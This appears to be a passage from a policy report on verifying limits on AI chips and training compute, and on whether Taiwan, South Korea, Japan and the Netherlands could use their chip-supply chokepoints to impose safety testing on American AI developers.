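Inspections are the most mature method. The operator provides a list of serial numbers and a plan of the site, and the inspectors compare them with the registry. They then choose racks at random, check the labels for tampering, switch on some machines and photograph what they find. They should also check people's identities. In the Super Micro smuggling case, prosecutors allege that one defendant posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection.

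Avellar and Grunewald suggest a cheaper check for small numbers of chips. An official would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. Data centres already replace faulty chips, so an occasional request should cause little disruption. A Dutch consulate or Taiwan's office in the United States could make the same request of an American data centre. No government has tried this method for AI chips.

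Video tours cost less than visits but are easier to fake, because AI can now generate convincing live video. Auditors would have to make unpredictable requests, such as asking a staff member to open a particular rack or hold up a code.

Inspectors also need to know which sites to visit. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can usually find a data centre with the computing capacity of 10,000 H100s, because it uses about 10 megawatts and needs unusually large cooling equipment. Smaller sites are harder to identify, because the cooling for 1,000 H100s looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and a facility with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. The 10,000 threshold comes from a single public study, and a determined government might hide a larger site.

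### Checking what the chips compute

The operator can show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions by keeping a record of each job, the chips it used and how long it ran. An inspector compares the total chip time recorded with the site's capacity, then repeats a sample of the jobs on separate computers to see whether the results match. If the recorded jobs account for nearly all the available chip time, too little is left for a large secret project.

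Cloud companies already keep much of this information for billing. Repeating the jobs is much harder, because it involves the developer's code, data and model weights. Scher and Thiergart call for a computing centre that both sides trust not to leak them, but admit this would be difficult to arrange. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records a digital fingerprint of everything entering or leaving a data centre, which inspectors could compare with the repeated jobs. The proposal does not cover how to repeat the jobs or deal with hidden communication devices.

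Measuring power use is a less intrusive check. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, attached a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. A detector given only examples of permitted work flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second segments that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It also detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with ordinary use, typically within three seconds.

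The detector's accuracy depended on its recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm level, the detector completely missed one form of hidden training. The experiment also used a very small model and did not test an operator who adjusted the disguise to fool the detector. The laboratory results are encouraging, but a data centre with tens of thousands of chips would be much harder to monitor.

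On-chip mechanisms would handle some of the checking and enforcement. Leading chips already have features that can confirm which software is running and keep data secret from the machine's owner. A more ambitious design puts a secure processor beside the AI chip, in a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could save samples of the AI chip's memory or restrict which other chips the AI chip communicates with. Metering every calculation on the chip would be even harder.

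Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of the secure processor in less than two years, then add it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues warn that operators can probably get around both on-chip checks and external sensors until research advances substantially. No published system is yet ready to check an unwilling developer's training at full scale.

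Some designs would also make a chip stop working unless it received regular permission. A cutoff could then take effect sooner, because the supplier could disable chips it had already delivered. But TSMC makes processors to Nvidia's designs and could not add such a feature without Nvidia's agreement. The US government would probably see the feature as a foreign kill switch and object as strongly as it would to Forethought's proposal.

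### The limits in MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI has written one of the most detailed sets of limits. Its draft, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI development from advancing towards superintelligence. It contains four main numbers:

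- No one may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs approval in advance, and inspectors may monitor it.
- No one may use more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further.
- Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s must be in a declared and monitored facility.

MIRI chose the cluster limit to support the training limits. Sixteen H100s, running at half their top speed with 8-bit numbers, would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days but would need two years to reach 10^24. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore do modest training but would struggle to build a prohibited model. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists.

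Governments would have 120 days to register their clusters, would update the register at least every 90 days, and would give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. Inspectors would follow new chips from fabrication to installation, and any factory the inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making them. Taiwan could take part without formally joining, much as it already accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA.

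A chokepoint holder could copy the register and the factory monitoring, but would have little chance of imposing the training limits on American companies. Those limits would have outlawed DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024 that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would prohibit training only above 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP.

### How many chips a large training run needs

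The size of a training limit determines how easily a supplier could enforce it. An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so suppose the developer achieves 40 percent of that speed for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP per chip

10^26 ÷ (3.5 × 10^21) ≈ 29,000 chips

At MIRI's 2025 price, 29,000 H100s would cost about $900 million. They would use roughly 29 megawatts, which is enough for satellites to detect. These figures would be very different for other limits.

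| Training run | H100s needed for 100 days | Could outsiders find an undeclared site? |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | Unlikely |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | Difficult |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | Probably, unless the owner hid it well |
| 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | Almost certainly |

Inspectors could use the same arithmetic to check workload records. A data centre with 50,000 H100s provides 5 million chip-days in 100 days, and a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 2.9 million. If inspectors confirmed how more than 2.1 million chip-days (42 percent) were used, too few would remain for such a run. Over a full year they would have to confirm about 84 percent, because the developer could spread the run across the year.

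A developer can also use fewer chips by training more slowly. About 7,900 H100s could complete the 10^26 FLOP run in a year, and satellites can't reliably detect a cluster that small.

### What weakens a training limit

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. MIRI cites a 2024 estimate that the computation needed falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 29,000 chips today would take about 9,700 next year and 3,200 the year after. A supplier trying to prevent a particular ability would have to keep lowering the limit, and within about a year the necessary cluster could be too small to find from outside. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone reduced the computation needed about sevenfold.

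Developers could also spread training across several sites. Six data centres with 5,000 chips each could together provide enough computation for the 10^26 run, although each would be below the satellite limit. Slow connections between sites make this less efficient, but the methods are improving. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the connections. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal links and an external link just fast enough to deliver text to customers but too slow for large-scale training. Inspectors would need access to the building to check that nobody had added a cable.

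Training is harder to recognise when it uses reinforcement learning, where a model attempts many tasks and the developer adjusts the model according to the results. MIRI's draft counts this as training, but much of the computation goes into producing the attempts, which can look like ordinary use. Producing them also requires less communication than other kinds of training, so a developer could do it at separate sites.

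A developer can make a finished model more capable without further training by giving it more time or running many copies together. A limit on training computation does not cover this. MIRI's draft acknowledges that checking how people use existing models is much harder than checking for new training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that running a model takes relatively few chips, so inspectors would have to monitor almost every relevant cluster to be confident.

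A supplier could avoid some of these problems by limiting the number of chips each developer received. It could check compliance mostly through its own sales records, and the limit would apply to training, reinforcement learning and everyday use alike. But the limit would also slow harmless work, and greater efficiency would still weaken it. It would reward careful developers only if the supplier allowed more chips to companies that met other conditions.

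### Comparing the commitments

The table applies the three tests to seven commitments a supplier might seek from an American developer. The judgements are based on the methods available in late 2026.

| Commitment | Visibility | Proof | Timing | Suitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register large data centres | Good for large sites | Easy, from images and sales records | Good, as the breach continues | Good |
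| Keep chips at declared sites | Fairly good, with a registry and location checks | Fairly easy, if a chip is missing | Usually good, if the owner wants more chips | Good |
| Limit training computation | Poor without workload records | Difficult without inspectors | Often too late for the current run | Needs inspectors |
| Secure model weights | Good for weak security, poor for theft | Possible through an audit | Good before a theft, useless after it | Needs inspectors |
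| Allow outside testing before release | Good for public models | Easy if no test took place | Too late for that model, useful for the next | Needs testers with access |
| Pause at a danger threshold | Depends on tests and inspectors | Easy to dispute | Often too late | Weak |
| Avoid specified military uses | Very poor | Very difficult | Poor | Very weak |

Registration and location requirements are best suited to chip conditions because the supplier can compare the developer's declarations with its own records. The other checks depend on these requirements, which do not make a model safer by themselves. A supplier could also require regular reports as a condition of future deliveries, as the United States did for some data-centre operators. The supplier can easily prove that a report is missing, even when it cannot tell what the company is hiding.

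Auditors could check weight security by examining who has access to a model and how much data can leave the building. A supplier should act on poor security before a theft, since stolen weights can be copied indefinitely. The audits would have to be confidential, because a published list of weaknesses would help thieves.

Outside testing is practical if the developer cooperates, but testers need to know they have the model the company will release. A secure area on the chip can produce a fingerprint of the weights during the test, and inspectors can compare it with the fingerprint of the released model. Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions of this check soon, although they doubted that existing chips could resist a powerful government. Internal use is a larger gap, because a company could run an untested model for its own research for months, and a supplier without inspectors might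 never find out.

Inspectors can check whether a developer has paused training more easily than whether it should pause. They can confirm that a declared cluster has no power, but they may disagree with the developer about whether its model has reached a danger threshold. MIRI's draft gives its technical body authority to stop a monitored training run if the model shows worrying abilities. A Dutch or Taiwanese ministry would need its own experts with similar access to training runs, and the developer would have to accept their judgement over its own.

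Military use is harder to check because governments keep it secret and because the same model can write commercial software and plan air strikes. A supplier might catch a careless front company by checking whether a customer's business matches its stated use, but this would reveal almost nothing about the Pentagon, which is unlikely to admit foreign inspectors.

Chip conditions are least useful for judging whether a developer's models are aligned, meaning that they reliably pursue the goals their makers intend. No accepted test can establish this, so a supplier could not say clearly what would count as a breach. Baker and colleagues argue more broadly that even if inspectors can confirm that a model meets a technical rule, someone still has to show that the rule reduces the danger.

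A supplier also cannot measure from outside whether an AI company's managers listen to their safety staff or rush a release. Interviews and whistleblower protections need no new technology and could start now, but they depend on employees being willing to talk. A supplier would do better to require specific actions, such as reporting serious incidents within a set time and letting safety staff speak to outside testers without a manager present.

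## Whether chip suppliers could impose safety conditions on American AI developers

Suppose the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea jointly announce in January 2027 that, from July, no company may receive new AI chips unless it lets experts from the four countries test each frontier model before release. Companies keep the chips they already have. Taiwan enforces the rule through its export licences for processors, South Korea through those for HBM, Japan through those for photoresist and the Netherlands through those for lithography machines.

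American developers might accept this if they could decide for themselves, since a few weeks of testing would set them back much less than losing a year's chips. But Washington would probably object to foreign governments testing American models under threat, and it could tell the companies to refuse. The rest of the scenario assumes that Washington tells them to refuse, so the four governments have to carry out the threat or withdraw it.

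### What the suppliers' export laws allow

The Dutch government already has most of the legal authority it would need to impose such conditions. Its 2023 licensing rule, *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders*, covers exports of advanced chipmaking equipment to any destination outside the EU, although China was the target. Officials can attach conditions to a licence and withdraw it if someone breaks them or if foreign and security policy gives them reason to. According to the explanatory note, they will use conditions mainly to ensure that a machine reaches its stated destination and that the buyer uses it properly. Attaching a condition about OpenAI's models to the licence for a TSMC machine would stretch that purpose, because OpenAI is several sales away from the machine.

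AI safety could fit the permitted grounds if the tests concern serious dangers. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) lets member states control exports of goods outside the EU's common list for reasons of public security or human rights. The Dutch note cites public security and mentions advanced weapons, weapons of mass destruction and other long-term risks to the Netherlands and its allies. A test of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon fits that reasoning fairly well, but a test for political bias does not. The EU's Court of Justice has also interpreted public security broadly, ruling in 1995 that it can cover a serious disturbance to foreign relations. However, as Boekestijn points out, Dutch export law provides no basis for commercial retaliation, so ministers would need a genuine security purpose.

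Officials can weigh foreign policy, security and the intended use when deciding each licence for goods on the EU's common list. The list has included more of ASML's machines since November 2025, according to Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025). If the Dutch government wanted a new national control instead, other EU members would expect it to consult them. In April 2025, the European Commission recommended a way to coordinate national lists, according to the slides *EU Export Controls regulatory updates*.

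Licensing rules also depend on the destination. ASML's EUV sales need licences, according to its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024). But the EU's main general permit, which covers most listed goods according to Ireland's Department of Enterprise, lets exporters send them to friendly countries without applying for each sale. The regulation's summary on EUR-Lex names the United States and Japan among these countries, but not Taiwan or South Korea. If the permit covers EUV machines, Dutch officials could stop ASML from using it for sales to Intel only if they reasonably suspected that ASML could not comply with the rules. This would leave only a small gap in the scenario, because most AI chips come from machines in Taiwan and South Korea.

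Servicing is harder to stop than new sales. The EU regulation requires a licence for technical assistance mainly when the assistance could support weapons of mass destruction or the military of a country under an arms embargo. Even then, it exempts the minimum work needed to maintain or repair a machine that ASML exported under licence. The US government wanted the Dutch government to restrict servicing in China in 2024, according to Fortune (2024), but restricting servicing for TSMC would probably need new Dutch legislation. Spare parts would be easier to restrict, because the 2023 rule also covers parts specially designed for the controlled machines.

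Japan, South Korea and Taiwan can add goods to their own control lists too, according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*. Japan used a 1949 trade law for its 2023 controls on chipmaking equipment. All three can also restrict particular buyers, but less broadly than the United States can. Japan's list of restricted buyers, for instance, covers only organisations involved with weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses, so it would be unlikely to cover an ordinary AI company. The four governments would be on firmer legal ground if they controlled a class of goods for every buyer and wrote the testing requirement into each licence.

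None of the four has a real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule (FDPR), so a company can avoid their controls by producing elsewhere. A World Bank analysis of Japan's 2019 controls, cited by CSIS, found that Japanese firms moved production of the controlled chemicals to subsidiaries in South Korea. In the scenario, Taiwan's licence would cover a processor exported from Hsinchu but not one that TSMC made in Arizona. The Arizona processor would still need memory, most of which comes from South Korea.

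Trade law would give Washington grounds for a complaint. The main treaty of the World Trade Organization (WTO) generally forbids restrictions on exports, with an exception for essential security interests, which mostly covers nuclear materials, military supplies and emergencies in international relations. A WTO panel ruled in 2019 that panels can review how governments use this exception, and it is doubtful that a testing requirement for commercial AI models would qualify. But a complaint would be awkward for the United States, which has long argued that each country may judge its own security interests. The WTO has also had no working appeals body since 2019, so a government that loses a case can block the ruling by appealing.

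### How soon developers would notice

A chip factory can stop if it runs out of a single input. Marciniak cites OECD figures showing that making a chip takes more than a thousand steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialised chemicals. Each of the four governments could therefore cause a shortage, but some could do so much faster than others.

| What stops | Who stops it | Delay before developers receive fewer chips than planned | Effect on deliveries |
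|---|---|---|---|
| New EUV machines | Netherlands | A year or more | They stop growing |
| Servicing and parts for EUV machines | Netherlands | About 4 to 9 months | They fall as machines break down |
| Photoresist | Japan | About 4 to 7 months | They stop once stocks run out |
| HBM | South Korea | About 2 to 5 months | They fall by most of the total |
| Wafers not yet started | Taiwan | About 4 to 6 months | They fall by most of the total |
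| Finished processors | Taiwan | Weeks to 3 months | They fall by most of the total |

These delays are rough estimates that add typical production times to a guess about inventories, which companies rarely disclose in detail. An advanced wafer spends about three months in the factory, and packaging and server assembly take several more weeks. Taiwan could act fastest by holding finished processors at the airport. If it only told TSMC to start no new wafers for AI chips, chips from wafers already in the factory would keep reaching customers for months.

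Six months' notice would also give developers time to stockpile chips. The Dutch and Japanese governments announced their equipment controls in March 2023 and enforced them that summer. Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023, according to a Financial Times analysis that CSIS cites. A chip shortage would make stockpiling harder for American companies, but they could outbid smaller buyers. The four governments could shorten the notice, but that would leave them less time to negotiate.

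### How much computing power a cutoff removes

A complete cutoff would freeze developers' stock of chips without shrinking it, so the loss depends on how fast they had planned to grow and how soon deliveries stop. If computing power would have multiplied by *g* over the year and deliveries continue normally for *d* months before stopping, then

share of the planned total at the end of the year = *g*^(*d*/12 − 1)

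With doubling, an immediate cutoff leaves half of the planned total, and one after three months leaves 2^(−0.75), or 59 percent.

| Planned growth in a year | Deliveries stop at once | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 50% | 59% | 71% |
| 3.7 times | 27% | 37% | 52% |

The 3.7 figure comes from Belfield's forecast for the largest training runs and is probably too high for chips alone. At the low end, ASML's EUV shipments were due to grow by about 35 percent in 2026. Computing power should grow faster than shipments because newer chips do more calculations per wafer. Doubling is a reasonable middle assumption.

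A halt in new EUV machines would have a much slower effect, because TSMC could keep making chips on the machines it had. Suppose developers start with 100 units of computing power and plan to double that each year for three years, which requires deliveries of 100, 200 and 400 units. If the halt holds deliveries at 100 a year, they would have 200 units after one year, as planned, but 300 instead of 400 after two and 400 instead of 800 after three. TSMC could reduce the effect further by making AI chips on machines that now make phone chips.

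Developers would also keep improving their methods, so a year later they could probably still train a noticeably better model on the same chips. A cutoff would slow American AI development, possibly by a lot, without stopping it. The US government might therefore have enough time to retaliate and wait for the four governments to give way.

### American retaliation

Some American measures would take effect sooner than most of the supplier measures. The president could announce tariffs within days, and an order like the one of June 2026 could cut foreign users off from American models within hours. But a ban on American software and parts would probably take months to disrupt a chipmaker or ASML.

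Financial sanctions would be more extreme. The US Treasury could bar a company from making or receiving dollar payments, and few international banks would risk handling them for it. The US government has mostly used this power against adversaries and their business partners. Using it on TSMC or ASML would damage American chipmaking too, but even a hint of sanctions could frighten investors.

The four governments would find a threat to withdraw military support the hardest to answer. *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*, from a policy institute at Bocconi University, reports that the United States brought its support for Ukraine into the negotiations when it pressed the Dutch over DUV machines. This is hard to reconcile with what former US officials told Dylan, which was that they had held back for the sake of the alliance. If the report is right, even an administration that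 valued its allies linked lithography to European security, and a less friendly one might do so more openly.

The four governments rank roughly as follows, from most to least exposed:

1. Taiwan depends on American weapons, possible American intervention and TSMC's American customers, and no other country could replace them.
2. South Korea relies on American troops and nuclear deterrence against North Korea. Washington can also put pressure on its chipmakers through tariffs and the licences for their Chinese factories.
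3. Japan also relies on American protection, especially during its dispute with China. But it has a larger and more varied economy, stronger armed forces than Taiwan and large holdings of US government bonds.
4. The Netherlands has NATO allies besides the United States, and the EU handles its trade policy. American tariffs on Dutch goods would probably become a dispute with the whole EU.

Whether Japan or South Korea ranks higher is debatable. A ranking of companies would also look different, because a single US government order could cut ASML off from an essential component.

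### Why each government would want to drop out

Washington would only need to persuade one or two of the four governments to leave. The payoffs below are invented to illustrate the problem. Each pair lists South Korea's payoff first and Taiwan's second.

| | Taiwan keeps the condition | Taiwan drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **South Korea keeps the condition** | 2, 2 | −3, 3 |
| **South Korea drops it** | 3, −3 | 0, 0 |

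If Taiwan and South Korea both keep the condition, each gains 4 from safer AI and loses 2 to retaliation. If only one keeps it, the pressure on developers is weaker and the safety gain falls to 2 for each country. The one that stays loses 5, because Washington can concentrate its retaliation on it, while the one that leaves gets a reward worth 1, such as a lower tariff. South Korea therefore does better by leaving, since it gets 3 instead of 2 if Taiwan stays and 0 instead of −3 if Taiwan leaves. Taiwan faces the same choice, so both leave and get nothing, although each would have gotten 2 if both had stayed.

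Companies would add to the temptation, since Samsung's foundry could win some of TSMC's customers if Taiwan stopped supplying processors. The United States faced a similar risk when it restricted sales to China on its own in October 2022. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* calls this a gamble, because Japanese and Dutch companies might have filled the gap left by American toolmakers. The Japanese and Dutch governments soon joined the restrictions, but Washington could offer and threaten far more than any of the four suppliers could.

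Joint, automatic measures could change the payoffs. Suppose the agreement imposes a penalty worth 2 on any member that leaves while the others stay. South Korea would then get 1 for leaving and 2 for staying, so it would stay if it expected Taiwan to do the same. The penalty would have to be automatic, because a government under American pressure might not vote to punish another for giving in to that pressure.

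The penalty alone would not help a government that expected the others to leave, since it would still face −3 by staying. The four could reduce this fear by passing their laws first and bringing them into force on the same day. They could also agree to compensate whichever member Washington targeted. The Netherlands would need the EU's help, because it cannot set its own tariffs and could hardly compensate Taiwan by itself.

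Even a well-designed agreement would fail if its members did not value the safety condition enough. If each government gained only 1 from safer AI instead of 4, both would be worse off keeping to the agreement than if neither had started. Taiwan's losses could also be much larger than those in the table, because it might lose American protection. It would probably need a stronger guarantee than the other three could give.

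### Five objections to using a chokepoint

Guy W-J's *The Limits of Leverage* raises five objections to turning chokepoints into diplomatic power, using ASML as the main example. He thinks none of them is insurmountable, and some apply less to a testing condition than to an outright ban.

His most practical worry is that a threat could weaken ASML's business. ASML sells only about forty EUV machines a year, by his figure, and improves them by working closely with a few leading customers. If it lost one, it would lose revenue and technical knowledge. A supporter could reply that ASML already has more demand than it can meet and would keep selling to anyone who accepted the condition. This is a good answer if the lost customer is Terafab, but a poor one if it is TSMC, which ASML could not easily replace as a buyer or a source of technical feedback.

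Guy W-J also argues that a country with strong leverage in one area may be vulnerable in many others. The Netherlands depends on the United States for defence, cloud computing and financial infrastructure, and he suspects that having ASML has brought the Dutch more foreign pressure. The record since 2018 largely supports him. The best response is to act with other suppliers and the EU, though the incentive to leave such a coalition limits how much this would help.

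Suppliers that impose conditions may also lose their leverage as customers find substitutes. Guy W-J compares a chokepoint to a bee sting, which the bee can use only once. After Japan restricted exports in 2019, South Korea replaced most Japanese hydrogen fluoride but not most Japanese photoresist, which shows that the loss can be partial and slow. If the condition is only a few weeks of testing, an AI company has little reason to spend billions avoiding it. Its government might still pay for alternatives, because the supplier could impose other conditions later.

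The fourth objection is that Western governments have little practice in directing private companies for strategic ends. They have the legal tools, as the Dutch government showed when it restricted ASML's exports and intervened at Nexperia. ASML's cooperation would be harder to secure. In 2024, after ASML said it might expand abroad, the Dutch government promised €2.5 billion to improve the region around the company's headquarters. Ministers would find it awkward to threaten ASML's best customers soon afterwards. They could reduce ASML's opposition by consulting it early and compensating it for lost sales.

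Finally, Guy W-J fears that founders will avoid countries that use their companies as weapons. A narrow, published rule should worry them less than sudden political demands. The Dutch government expected its 2023 licence rule to bring about 24 applications at the start and 20 a year after that, from a very small number of companies. A condition on those licences would not directly affect most Dutch start-ups, though it might discourage the few that hoped to become the next ASML.

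### Whether any of the four has asked

No public evidence shows that any of the four governments has made chip supplies depend on the safety of American AI. The Dutch record is the most informative because ministers have spent much of 2026 explaining their chip policy to parliament and the press. They have asked instead for the freedom to keep selling older machines to China.

In November Sjoerdsma said that if the MATCH Act became law, he would ask the US government not to enforce it and would consider countermeasures with the EU. Ma's *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (2026) reports this in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, citing Reuters. In a December letter to Congress, the Dutch parliament argued that the bill could undermine the technological lead it was meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink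 MATCH Act* (2026).

The absence of reports is fairly good evidence that AI safety conditions were not a public Dutch priority. It is weaker evidence about private talks, where officials could have mentioned model testing without anyone reporting it. It is also weaker evidence about Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, whose officials may have discussed the idea in local debates that received little attention abroad. A formal threat to withhold chips would be much harder to keep secret, because companies would have to prepare for it.

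### Reporting, joint action and market rules

The suppliers could make a much smaller demand by asking only for information. Taiwan could require TSMC and its customers to report how many AI processors go to each large data centre, and South Korea could collect matching figures for HBM. The EU regulation already requires a statement of intended use for most individual licences, so the Netherlands could ask for similar information about the factories that buy ASML's machines. The reports would show who could train the largest models. American companies might object to revealing their purchases, but keeping the reports confidential could address much of that concern. Washington would have less reason to punish a request for sales data than a threat to stop sales.

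The same export licences could do much more if the US government were willing, as Belfield's chip agreement assumes. An American president who wanted testing but could not get a law through Congress might welcome a Taiwanese condition on chips bound for American data centres. Opponents would accuse the president of going around Congress, and a successor could press Taiwan to drop the condition.

Belfield also discusses a US-led partnership in which the American government, its allies and leading Western AI companies would jointly fund very large computing clusters. Allies could make their contribution depend on testing and security rules. American companies might accept conditions attached to an investment more readily than a threat. Smaller investors would still have little influence if the companies could raise the money elsewhere.

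The EU can already regulate American models through its own market, without requiring ASML to turn away customers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, test the models for weaknesses and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

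Other suppliers could also use domestic law. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, includes safety duties for very large models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) compares the rules these jurisdictions have adopted and says that researchers have paid less attention to such laws than to general strategies for middle powers.

Market rules could still bring American retaliation, since the US government often treats European technology laws as trade barriers. But the Commission can apply them to one company at a time and require changes without causing a worldwide chip shortage. A developer could avoid the rules by keeping a model out of Europe, though it would lose a large market. It could then keep using the model for its own research in California, where European market rules would have little effect but a condition on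 its next chips might matter.
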